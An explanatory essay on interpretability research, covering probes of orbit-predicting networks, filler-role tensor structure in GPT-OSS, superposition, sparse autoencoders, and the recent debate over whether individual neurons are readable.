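A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this one's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. They concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb instead of a single law.

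*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and assigned each an arbitrary symbol, so neighbouring positions started out unrelated. After training, the network had only a rough map of space, a poor basis for calculating distances.

Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and simpler orbits around a single sun. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. A long record lets a network fit an ellipse and continue it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. With only two positions, it can instead use the force to calculate a short step ahead:

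next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse. The table shows R², which is 1 when a probe predicts a quantity perfectly.

| Positions visible to the network | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long record had a world model closer to Kepler's than to Newton's, and it made better long-range predictions. A researcher who probed it only for force would have got a score of 0.9 and might have credited it with a theory of gravity. Kepler's quantities and Newton's are mathematically related, so a probe can partly recover one set from the other. Liu and colleagues' evidence also comes from probes, so it doesn't prove that either network uses what the probes found in its calculations.

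Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, objected that retraining the network changes the representations it is supposed to test. When they repeated the orbit experiment, retraining made the network discard speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and rely on constants such as mass. This fits Vafa and colleagues' strange formulas, three of which contain only a mass. Linear probes on the unchanged network recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.9, while methods that retrained the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

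These results are compatible if the network contains information about force but doesn't readily use it for a new task. In that case, the retraining test shows that people shouldn't rely on the network to apply Newton's law elsewhere, but it doesn't show how the network predicts orbits. To explain a predicted orbit by gravity, someone would have to change the force represented in the activations, as Li and colleagues did with the colour of a disc, and see whether the predicted path bends as Newton's law requires.

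## GPT-OSS: sentence and formula structure found in a language model's vectors

Othello-GPT can represent a board as a sum of separate features, because it needs only a few directions for each of the 64 squares. Sentences are harder to represent as a sum, because word order matters. Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding up one vector (a list of numbers) for each word. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), they add up to (4, 3) in either order. The word "chase" adds the same numbers either way, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. Formulas have the same problem, since adding one vector per symbol would not distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4.

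Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because a network has to bind each word to its position. Language models must solve it, since they can tell who chased whom. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that many networks solve it in a way that Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist and co-author, proposed in the 1980s. The paper's most detailed tests used GPT-OSS, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published.

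### The case against networks in 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, explained why giving each combination of word and position its own feature, such as "cats as subject", does not solve the problem. The features "Mary as subject" and "Mary as object" have nothing in common except the word "Mary" in the labels people gave them. These features also fail to distinguish some longer sentences. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" have the same features: John and Bill as subjects, Mary and Sally as objects, and a loving and a hating.

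To tell these apart, a network would need features as specific as "the one who loves Mary", and would soon need about as many features as the language has sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that the number of well-formed twenty-word English sentences is of the same order as the number of seconds in the history of the universe.

Symbols avoid this explosion because the expression "John loves Mary" literally contains the expression "Mary", which can appear in other places too. A symbolic machine can have one rule that turns any expression of the form "P and Q" into P, however long P is. In a network of labelled nodes, activity in the node "A and B" might cause activity in the node "A", but the network would run in exactly the same way with different labels. (The driving system that cited a red light when it stopped for a pedestrian had this kind of label.)

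Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This left supporters of networks with a dilemma. Networks without structured representations can't explain why thought is systematic, but networks with them merely implement a symbolic system, much as transistors implement a program, so the theory of thought is still a theory of symbols.

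### Multiplying words by positions

Smolensky's answer was the tensor product representation, which he first presented in 1987. It represents a sentence as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as subject or object. Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector.

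For example, let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1), with the vectors for cats and dogs unchanged. The verb can be left out because it is the same in both sentences.

| | Filler and role | Product or sum |
|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject | (1, 2) and (1, 1) | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| Dogs as object | (3, 1) and (1, −1) | (3, −3, 1, −1) |
| "Cats chase dogs" | add the two products | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
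| Dogs as subject | (3, 1) and (1, 1) | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Cats as object | (1, 2) and (1, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| "Dogs chase cats" | add the two products | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The two sentences now have different vectors. We can find the subject of the first sentence by averaging the first two numbers of its vector, then the last two. This gives (1, 2), the vector for cats. The object drops out because its 3 and −3 cancel, and so do its 1 and −1. The same calculation on the second sentence gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

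This recovery, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role's vector is a combination of the others. Two-number role vectors therefore have room for only two roles, and adding the verb would take vectors of at least three numbers. The general formula for a sentence's vector E is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector of a filler, rᵢ is the vector of its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication in the table. W is a set of weights that resizes, stretches and rotates the result, and b is a fixed vector added every time. A later layer of a network can easily undo this last step, although the numbers it produces may look meaningless to a person.

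This answers part of the 1988 argument. "Dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" now share the vector for dogs, so a network that has learned 80 nouns and ten roles needs 90 vectors instead of 800 separate features. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also required the parts of a symbol to physically exist and cause the system's behaviour, and none of the four numbers in (4, −2, 3, 1) stands for cats. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still argued that Smolensky's solution did not work.

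Smolensky had shown how to build such vectors, but not whether networks would learn them. In 1990, he thought the existing learning methods were too weak to test this.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues tested this with a method called DISCOVER. One of their simplest networks reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its first half turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and its second half produces the reversed list from that vector.

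The researchers first choose the fillers and roles, here letters and their positions. They train a model that consists only of Smolensky's formula, adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until its output is as close as possible to the network's own vector. They then give the formula's vector to the second half of the network. The score is the percentage of new lists for which the whole output is correct.

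The score depends heavily on the choice of roles. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the formula scored at least 99.98 percent in all ten networks trained to reverse lists. It did badly when the roles gave only the position from the left, or no position at all. Another set of roles identified each letter by its neighbours. This set had 729 roles, compared with 21 for positions from both ends, but the formula scored lower with it, so the formula's success doesn't come simply from having more numbers to adjust.

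The team repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. When the formula used positions from both ends, its average score was above 99 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3 percent in the other. When the team trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, which makes the original order irrelevant, a formula without positions also worked fairly well. Hinton's family network had likewise left out the sex of the person asked about, which it did not need.

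A high score does not prove that a network makes every distinction in the formula. A network that stored only positions from the left would still fit a formula with positions from both ends, because that formula includes everything the network stores.

### The full stop at the end of a sentence

Language models have a vector for each token (usually a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in each layer. The team began with the vector for the full stop, because the model has processed the whole sentence by that point. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave that network the formula's vector instead.

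They did this with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", a formula with roles for subject, verb and object worked perfectly. For lists of three to five nouns, it worked about as well as the models' real vectors.

For more complicated sentences, the separate network reconstructed 71 percent exactly from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96 percent from the formula's vectors. McCoy and colleagues think the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and the formula supplies a clean one. That is plausible, but it means the formula describes a cleaner representation than the model has.

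The best roles for these sentences described word order rather than grammar, even when the researchers trained the separate network to output the sentence's grammatical structure. The vector at the full stop seems to represent the sentence more as an ordered list of words than as a grammatical diagram.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

A separate network read the structure, so these tests did not show that the language models themselves use it. To test this in GPT-OSS, the researchers replaced the model's vectors for the whole problem with the formula's vectors in all 25 layers, then had the model write its answer. They left only the vectors for the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged.

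GPT-OSS was tested on six tasks: arithmetic with three numbers, logical deductions called syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence, such as making it passive. It normally gets 76 percent of the syllogisms right and at least 94 percent on every other task. With the best roles, its accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task, and the largest gap was in arithmetic. This comparison counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-OSS makes the same mistakes with the formula's vectors as with its own.

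The best roles differed for each task. In arithmetic, a role might be "the second number, which is negative, in an expression that has had only a plus sign so far". The researchers used 185 roles for arithmetic and 3,771 for the Python programs. In the three tasks that used sentences, roles based only on word order did nearly as well as grammatical ones. The formula also needed each token's vector to include the earlier tokens.

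### Changing a 3 to an 8

Since the formula is a sum, a researcher can subtract one filler-role pair and add another. Take the expression −2 + 3 × −4. The edit is

vector for −2 + 3 × −4, minus "3 as second number", plus "8 as second number"

If GPT-OSS relies on this structure, its answer should change from −14 to −34, as if the user had typed an 8. Such edits worked 97.8 percent of the time. They change every number in the vector by a precise amount, as well as the vectors of later tokens, which carry traces of the 3.

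The researchers could also keep a word and change its role. In one example, they moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists". GPT-OSS then responded as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an expression | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
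| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a clause such as "who the spy helped" | 95.8% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the spy" | 89.2% |

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, which succeeded 90.3 percent of the time on average. Most of the types in the table did better than that. When they edited only the vector of the word concerned, replacing a word worked almost as reliably, but moving one worked much less well. A word's identity is stored mostly in its own vector, and information about its position is spread over later tokens.

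These edits might have moved words by counting positions, without any use of grammar. To check this, the researchers compared two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, they wanted to move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, so that it described the librarian. Grammatically, the first edit moves it from a phrase about the dancer into the object, while the second moves it from the object into a phrase about the tutor. If GPT-OSS tracked only word positions, either edit should work on either sentence.

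In tests with phrases like these, the right edit worked at least 94 percent of the time, and the wrong edit, the one for the other sentence, worked at most 7 percent of the time. With clauses such as "who the professor stops", the wrong edit worked up to 61 percent of the time. GPT-OSS therefore uses grammatical structure in these tasks, but in some kinds of sentence the edits do not cleanly separate grammatical structure from word order.

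The edits also suggest that these vectors meet the old demand that the parts of a representation cause behaviour. Subtracting the vector for "3 as second number" and adding the one for "8 as second number" changes GPT-OSS's answer in the predicted way, even though no single number in the model stands for the 3.

### Words in places the formula had not seen

A successful edit doesn't prove that GPT-OSS combines words and roles systematically. The model might have a separate feature for every word-role pair, as in the proposal that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. If the formula has enough adjustable numbers, it can reproduce that arrangement by fitting each pair separately.

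To distinguish the two, the researchers left some pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, the data used for fitting might include C in other positions and other letters in third place, but never C as the third letter of a list. The formula can predict the missing vector only if the network combines letters and positions in a regular way.

They compared the results with a demanding baseline. When n pairs are missing, the baseline assumes that the formula gets all the other words right and that the n remaining words are placed at random in the n remaining positions. The chance of getting them all right is 1/n!, which is 50 percent for two missing pairs and about 17 percent for three.

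As a check, the researchers built one network that used Smolensky's formula and another that had an unrelated vector for each pair. The formula matched both networks well when the researchers fitted it to every pair, but when they left some pairs out, it could predict the missing ones only for the first network. An ordinary DISCOVER score is therefore weak evidence of systematic binding, and successfully predicting missing pairs is much stronger evidence.

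The formula clearly beat the baseline for the full stops in all seven language models, though not in the first layer of every model. In GPT-OSS, it also clearly beat the baseline on five of the six tasks, all except arithmetic. In the runs that the researchers used to tune the method, the formula got 43 percent of arithmetic problems right with two pairs missing, compared with 94 percent of syllogisms and 100 percent on the other tasks. The edit that changes 3 to 8 works, but it may rely on a separate feature for each number in each position, which would explain the low arithmetic score. Alternatively, ten digits may be too few for the formula to learn how digits and positions combine, especially with some pairs missing.

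### Symbols, or nearly symbols

At least in these tasks, the models seem to have learned something much like symbols, although nobody built it in. Language models are therefore no longer obvious support for theories of the mind that do without symbols. Supporters of the 1988 argument could reply that the models fit the second half of their dilemma, in which a network implements a symbolic system.

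McCoy and colleagues prefer an intermediate view, that networks approach a symbolic system without ever quite becoming one. Part of their evidence is that the edits worked only about 90 percent of the time, but this is weak support because an edit can also fail if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles. The complicated sentences are better evidence, because the formula's cleaner vectors performed better on them than the model's own.

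Networks are also less systematic than their vectors suggest. In a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn regular vectors only for combinations in its training data. If so, finding a regular structure in a network's vectors doesn't show that it can handle new combinations, the ability that systematicity was supposed to explain.

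Other networks may do similar tasks without such a structure. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, develop graded versions of number symbols. Shallow transformers learned very different solutions that don't depend on such a running record. A symbolic explanation that fits one network can therefore be wrong for another that does the same task.

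### What the formula explains

The formula supports a limited, tested explanation of GPT-OSS's answers. Someone can say that the model answered −14 partly because it represented the second number as 3, and can support this claim by changing the 3 in the model's representation. The formula doesn't explain how the model multiplied. It adds a separate contribution for each number and has no term for 3 × −4, so GPT-OSS has to compute the product from the vectors by other means. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather without explaining how feathers grow.

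The researchers chose the roles using what they knew about arithmetic and grammar, and tested how well each choice fitted. If GPT-OSS uses a distinction that nobody thought of, DISCOVER will not identify it. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles, but someone would then have to work out what they meant, as Hinton did with his units.

All six tasks also have exact rules, so a programmer could write a short program for each. Most conversation lacks such rules, because a sentence's meaning may depend on tone or on what is likely to be true. The formula was tested on tasks where these hardly matter.

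The vectors contain more than the formula captures. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, measured how much of the variation in a model's vectors the formula could reproduce, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It reproduced over 90 percent for models built to produce a single vector per sentence, but for language models, including GPT-OSS, they report only that the figure was over 60 percent. The remainder may be irrelevant to who saw whom and still affect what the model writes next.

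### Other methods as special cases

Zhang and McCoy also argue that filler-role structure can explain why several ways of studying networks work. One is the vector analogy, as in "king − man + woman ≈ queen". Their version uses lists of numbers:

(2 1 7) − (3 1 0) + (3 5 0) ≈ (2 5 7)

Here each list stands for a network's vector for that list. The second and third lists differ only in the middle, so subtracting one from the other leaves "5 in the middle" minus "1 in the middle". This difference turns the first list into the answer. In networks trained on lists of six numbers, the right vector was the closest match 99.2 percent of the time.

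A linear probe is then a form of unbinding. In the example with cats and dogs, averaging pairs of numbers to find the subject is such a probe. Zhang and McCoy calculated probes directly from the fitted formula, and these were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way. The calculated probes for subject and object share their word vectors, so their accuracy also suggests that the network uses related vectors for the same word in different positions. Training each probe separately would not reveal this connection.

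They similarly derived sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features. They also reproduced the results of activation patching, in which researchers copy a vector from one prompt into another and see how the answer changes. In three language models, edits calculated from the formula had almost the same effects as copied vectors, with correlations above 0.999.

A list of features can therefore be correct but incomplete. It may include "actor as subject" and "actor as object" without showing that the two share a part. Probes can also miss information. In two kinds of recurrent network that reproduced lists of numbers perfectly, probes often failed to read the number at some positions.

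The evidence for this unifying account covers only part of its scope. Zhang and McCoy used lists of a fixed length and sentences built from a single template, with 77 occupations and five verbs, and they specified the fillers and roles themselves. Their derivations show that filler-role vectors would make all these methods work, but not whether the same structure underlies earlier results on other material, such as the board in Othello-GPT, which did not require choosing between a subject and an object.

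## The cat-and-car neuron: whether a network's own units can be read

The formula for GPT-OSS describes structure spread over whole vectors. A simpler approach is to work out what each neuron in a network responds to. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues tried this in a 2020 paper, *Zoom In*, on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Some neurons were easy to describe, such as those that responded to curves, but others responded to things that seemed unrelated. The best-known of these, described in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

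Researchers call a neuron with several apparently unrelated meanings polysemantic. Such a neuron makes the network's answers harder to explain, because its activity alone doesn't show whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

Olah and Cammarata had also found a car detector that appeared to feed into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. They explained this as superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons stores unrelated features in the same neurons.

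### Three features in two neurons

Two neurons can hold two features without mixing them up, as long as the features' directions are at right angles. A third direction can't be at right angles to both, so the best a network can do is to spread the three evenly, 120 degrees apart. For example:

- cat: (0.87, 0.5)
- car: (−0.87, 0.5)
- flower: (0, −1)

The second neuron now has the same activation, 0.5, for a cat and for a car. To read a feature, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and add the results. For a picture of a cat, the reading for "car" is 0.87 × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5, or about −0.5.

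| In the picture | Activations | Cat reading | Car reading | Flower reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cat, car and flower | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None of them | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a picture contains only one of the three, the network can read it correctly by treating negative readings as zero, which leaves only the right feature. With a cat and a car, both readings are half as strong as they should be. With all three, the features cancel out and the activations are the same as for an empty picture. These errors are called interference. They matter little for features that rarely occur together, so a network can represent many more features by superposing those.

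Mixed neurons don't prove superposition, though. For example, two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) share both neurons without interfering. A neuron or direction may also track a single property that nobody has recognized. In a discussion of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a commenter imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics looking at a direction that tracks entropy. The inputs that activate it might look like a jumble to this researcher.

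### A longer list with mostly zeros

If features are in superposition, researchers have to separate them before reading them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Chris Potts of Stanford University, a critic of the method, explains in *Methodological disaster zone* that it is meant to disentangle overlapping directions so that each feature gets its own place in a longer list.

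The autoencoder first turns a layer's activations x into a list h, which has one number for each feature and is much longer than x. It then multiplies each of these numbers by the direction of its feature and adds up the results, to get as close as possible to the original activations:

h = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Vh + c

The directions are the columns of V. Nobody specifies the features beforehand. In the original version, training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize

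loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activations into the longer list and rebuild them perfectly, which would explain nothing. The penalty pushes most of the list to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each input with a few features. Many newer versions keep only the largest few numbers in h instead of using a penalty.

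Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions in the example. For a cat, it turns (0.87, 0.5) into (1, 0, 0) and rebuilds the activations exactly, so the loss is just λ. For a cat and a car, it turns (0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuilds (0, 0.5). The right two features are active, but at half strength, and the loss is 0.25 + λ.

Researchers also use transcoders, which have the same design but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the activations they are given.

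In 2023, Anthropic researchers tried a sparse autoencoder on a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A person rated how well they could interpret the neurons, and the median score was 0 out of 14, which meant they could not form any hypothesis about what a neuron represented. The autoencoder found combinations of neurons, called features, that were much easier to describe, including one for God. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the excitement that followed, as tens of millions of dollars went into the field. Researchers moved on to much larger models and used features to trace the steps behind particular answers.

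### Readable features in a random network

The optimism had faded by 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model, and features often turned out to be vaguer than their labels. The God feature, for instance, might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Using features for practical tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

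An especially awkward result came in 2025, when Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automated system rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Online discussions compared this to a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead salmon. In one discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a commenter accepted the result but attributed part of it to the program that labels the features.

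That reply is plausible because even a random network computes different activations for different words. An autoencoder can find a feature that is active on one particular word, and a program can easily label it, but the label may describe only the text and not anything the network has learned. When Li and colleagues probed Othello-GPT for the state of the board, they made the same comparison with an untrained network, and the probe did far worse there. A sparse autoencoder's features need a similar check before their labels can count as evidence of what a network has learned.

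The features also leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when researchers replace one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-authored the "mine and yours" study of Othello-GPT, replied that it is hard to convert the drop in performance into computing power reliably, and that autoencoders may be useful despite such losses.

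Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary network, so we can't count how many of them an autoencoder has found. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model whose true features are known, and trained it on children's stories. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at a time. A layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, which is the kind of sum autoencoders are meant to separate into its parts.

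They gave an autoencoder and a transcoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. On a scale where 1 means identical, the transcoder's directions had an average similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, and the autoencoder's had 0.47. So even under ideal conditions, the autoencoder's features were often poor matches for the units that performed the computation.

### A cat, a car and the corner of a pool table

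Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, reversed his position in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and his colleagues had misread the cat-and-car neuron. He looked again at the pictures that activate it, asked what single thing they might have in common, and saw in about five seconds that it was a V shape, which a pointed cat face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it.

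Any two things have something in common, so it is easy to find a shared property afterwards. The pool table and the round shapes are better evidence, because no one would expect them from the description "cats and cars". But the 2020 description also included cat legs, which are less obviously V-shaped. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature, so the new description only partly replaces the old one.

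He also reinterprets the car detector that fed into dog neurons. He reports that no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to hide the car, so the network was not storing anything there. This was the only circuit of its kind that he and Olah had published, and he knows of no other with the right structure.

His broader evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When he and Olah first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the size and the training data, and he could then easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specific ones. They did not have more neurons that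 mixed unrelated features, as they should have if networks superpose features because they run out of neurons.

This is a good argument against superposition as the main cause of InceptionV1's neurons being hard to read, though "easily interpretable" is his own judgement. It doesn't show that superposition never happens. Korznikov and colleagues trained a compact set of neurons to imitate a layer of their story model, and each compact neuron ended up combining about 150 of the originals. But they forced the compression, so their result shows that a network can combine neurons this way when it has too few of them, without showing that ordinary training does the same.

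Cammarata explains mixed neurons in language models by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect patterns related to the one it started with, then patterns related to those. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take this for an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron responded to "pr", to some Bengali text, and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found they contained words with "pr".

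These cases support the point by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim that a network's concepts may have no existing names. They also show how much freedom an interpreter has. If an explanation can follow any chain of associations, as from "iy" to "do it yourself", it is hard to say which mixtures would count as unrelated. Cammarata responds by tracking the neuron during training, which at least shows whether it began responding to each new thing in the order his account requires.

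### Can people describe a neuron?

The debate since October has treated three separate questions as one: whether people can describe a neuron, whether the description predicts what the neuron does, and whether descriptions of many neurons explain a single decision. Cammarata's most quoted figures concern the first question.

They come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in such a model multiplies two numbers computed from its input, so its activation can be strongly positive or negative. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides poles and counts them separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and his team does not yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent.

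Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on his choices, especially on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron is strongly active on text about the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include text about other voyages and steam engines, so it looks less specific if all of them count. His tools also made mistakes. One looked only at earlier text, so it labeled some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated when they came just before the word "boat". In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons did not look like arbitrary mixtures, judged by their strong activations.

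Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about how to count a neuron's meanings. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for Anthropic by Shone and Dunlap (2026), describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by what activates it, but one if judged by its effect, because in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John".

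Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view that truly mixed signals are rare, though it uses a narrower definition than his "one main job". It is consistent with the older finding that a neuron can be active in unrelated texts.

Cammarata's 90 percent is not directly comparable with the 1.7 percent of neurons that his own project at OpenAI found interpretable in 2023, though many reports set the two figures side by side. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 neurons. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and then tried to predict the neuron's activations from it. For 1.7 percent of neurons, the description predicted the activations well enough to pass by the project's most generous measure. Cammarata's 90 percent is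 a judgement about how many jobs each pole has. The models, the tools and the treatment of weak activations also differ. Zvi Mowshowitz also writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the comparison is not "apples-to-apples".

A better comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata used current AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL, taking a random sample of 500 neurons. He estimates that about 70 percent have one main meaning. The network had not changed since 2023, so the whole difference between 1.7 and 70 percent must come from better tools and a different standard. No one has yet published how many of the descriptions of those 500 neurons would pass the 2023 test.

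### Does the description predict anything?

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), does test prediction. It studies another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts: a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers then gave to a language model that acted as a judge.

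Given a description, the judge could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a description can be much too broad and still pass. For example, "American places" might do well for a neuron that responds to text about Colorado if the random text is a recipe or code.

In the more demanding test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation for each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, then substituted the predicted activations. On text where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. A wrong description would repair little, so this is much better evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. In a third test, the judge wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10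 billion tokens.

All of this works best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that the weak ones matter little. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the experts to zero for each token, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. They also sorted each neuron's activations into modes, according to how other parts of the network produced and used them. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. But they accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one that mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A description that mentions only Colorado would be right nearly all the time, but wrong when the neuron responds to tornadoes.

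Other researchers have also returned to neurons, using independent methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model matches a verb to its subject, which is about as few units as are needed with autoencoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features were copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions.

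In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, such copies made up only 6 to 37 percent of the transcoders' features, depending on model size, but 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations. They also made up most of the features that recurred when Shabalin and Piotrowski compared two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. About 9,800 of 32,000 features matched closely, and about 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. Both transcoders had learned only from the layer's inputs and outputs, so finding the same neurons is good evidence that those neurons are real units of the computation. It also means that some of the success of transcoders came from reading neurons.

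But in the same study, almost no features in early layers matched neurons. Neurons were as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder over the full range. Transcoders were also much better at picking out particular two-word phrases. For 76 percent of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself, while single neurons did so for almost none. The model must represent such a specific concept somewhere, but it may not have a single neuron dedicated to it.

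### Do many descriptions explain one answer?

Even with a good description of every neuron, someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer has to combine many descriptions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's test of weak activations on 23 models and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent.

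| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed rises about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore cleaner by Goodfire's measure, but a complete account of one token is much longer. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a group of always-on neurons, which they had left untouched. With that group included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of active neurons instead of 8.

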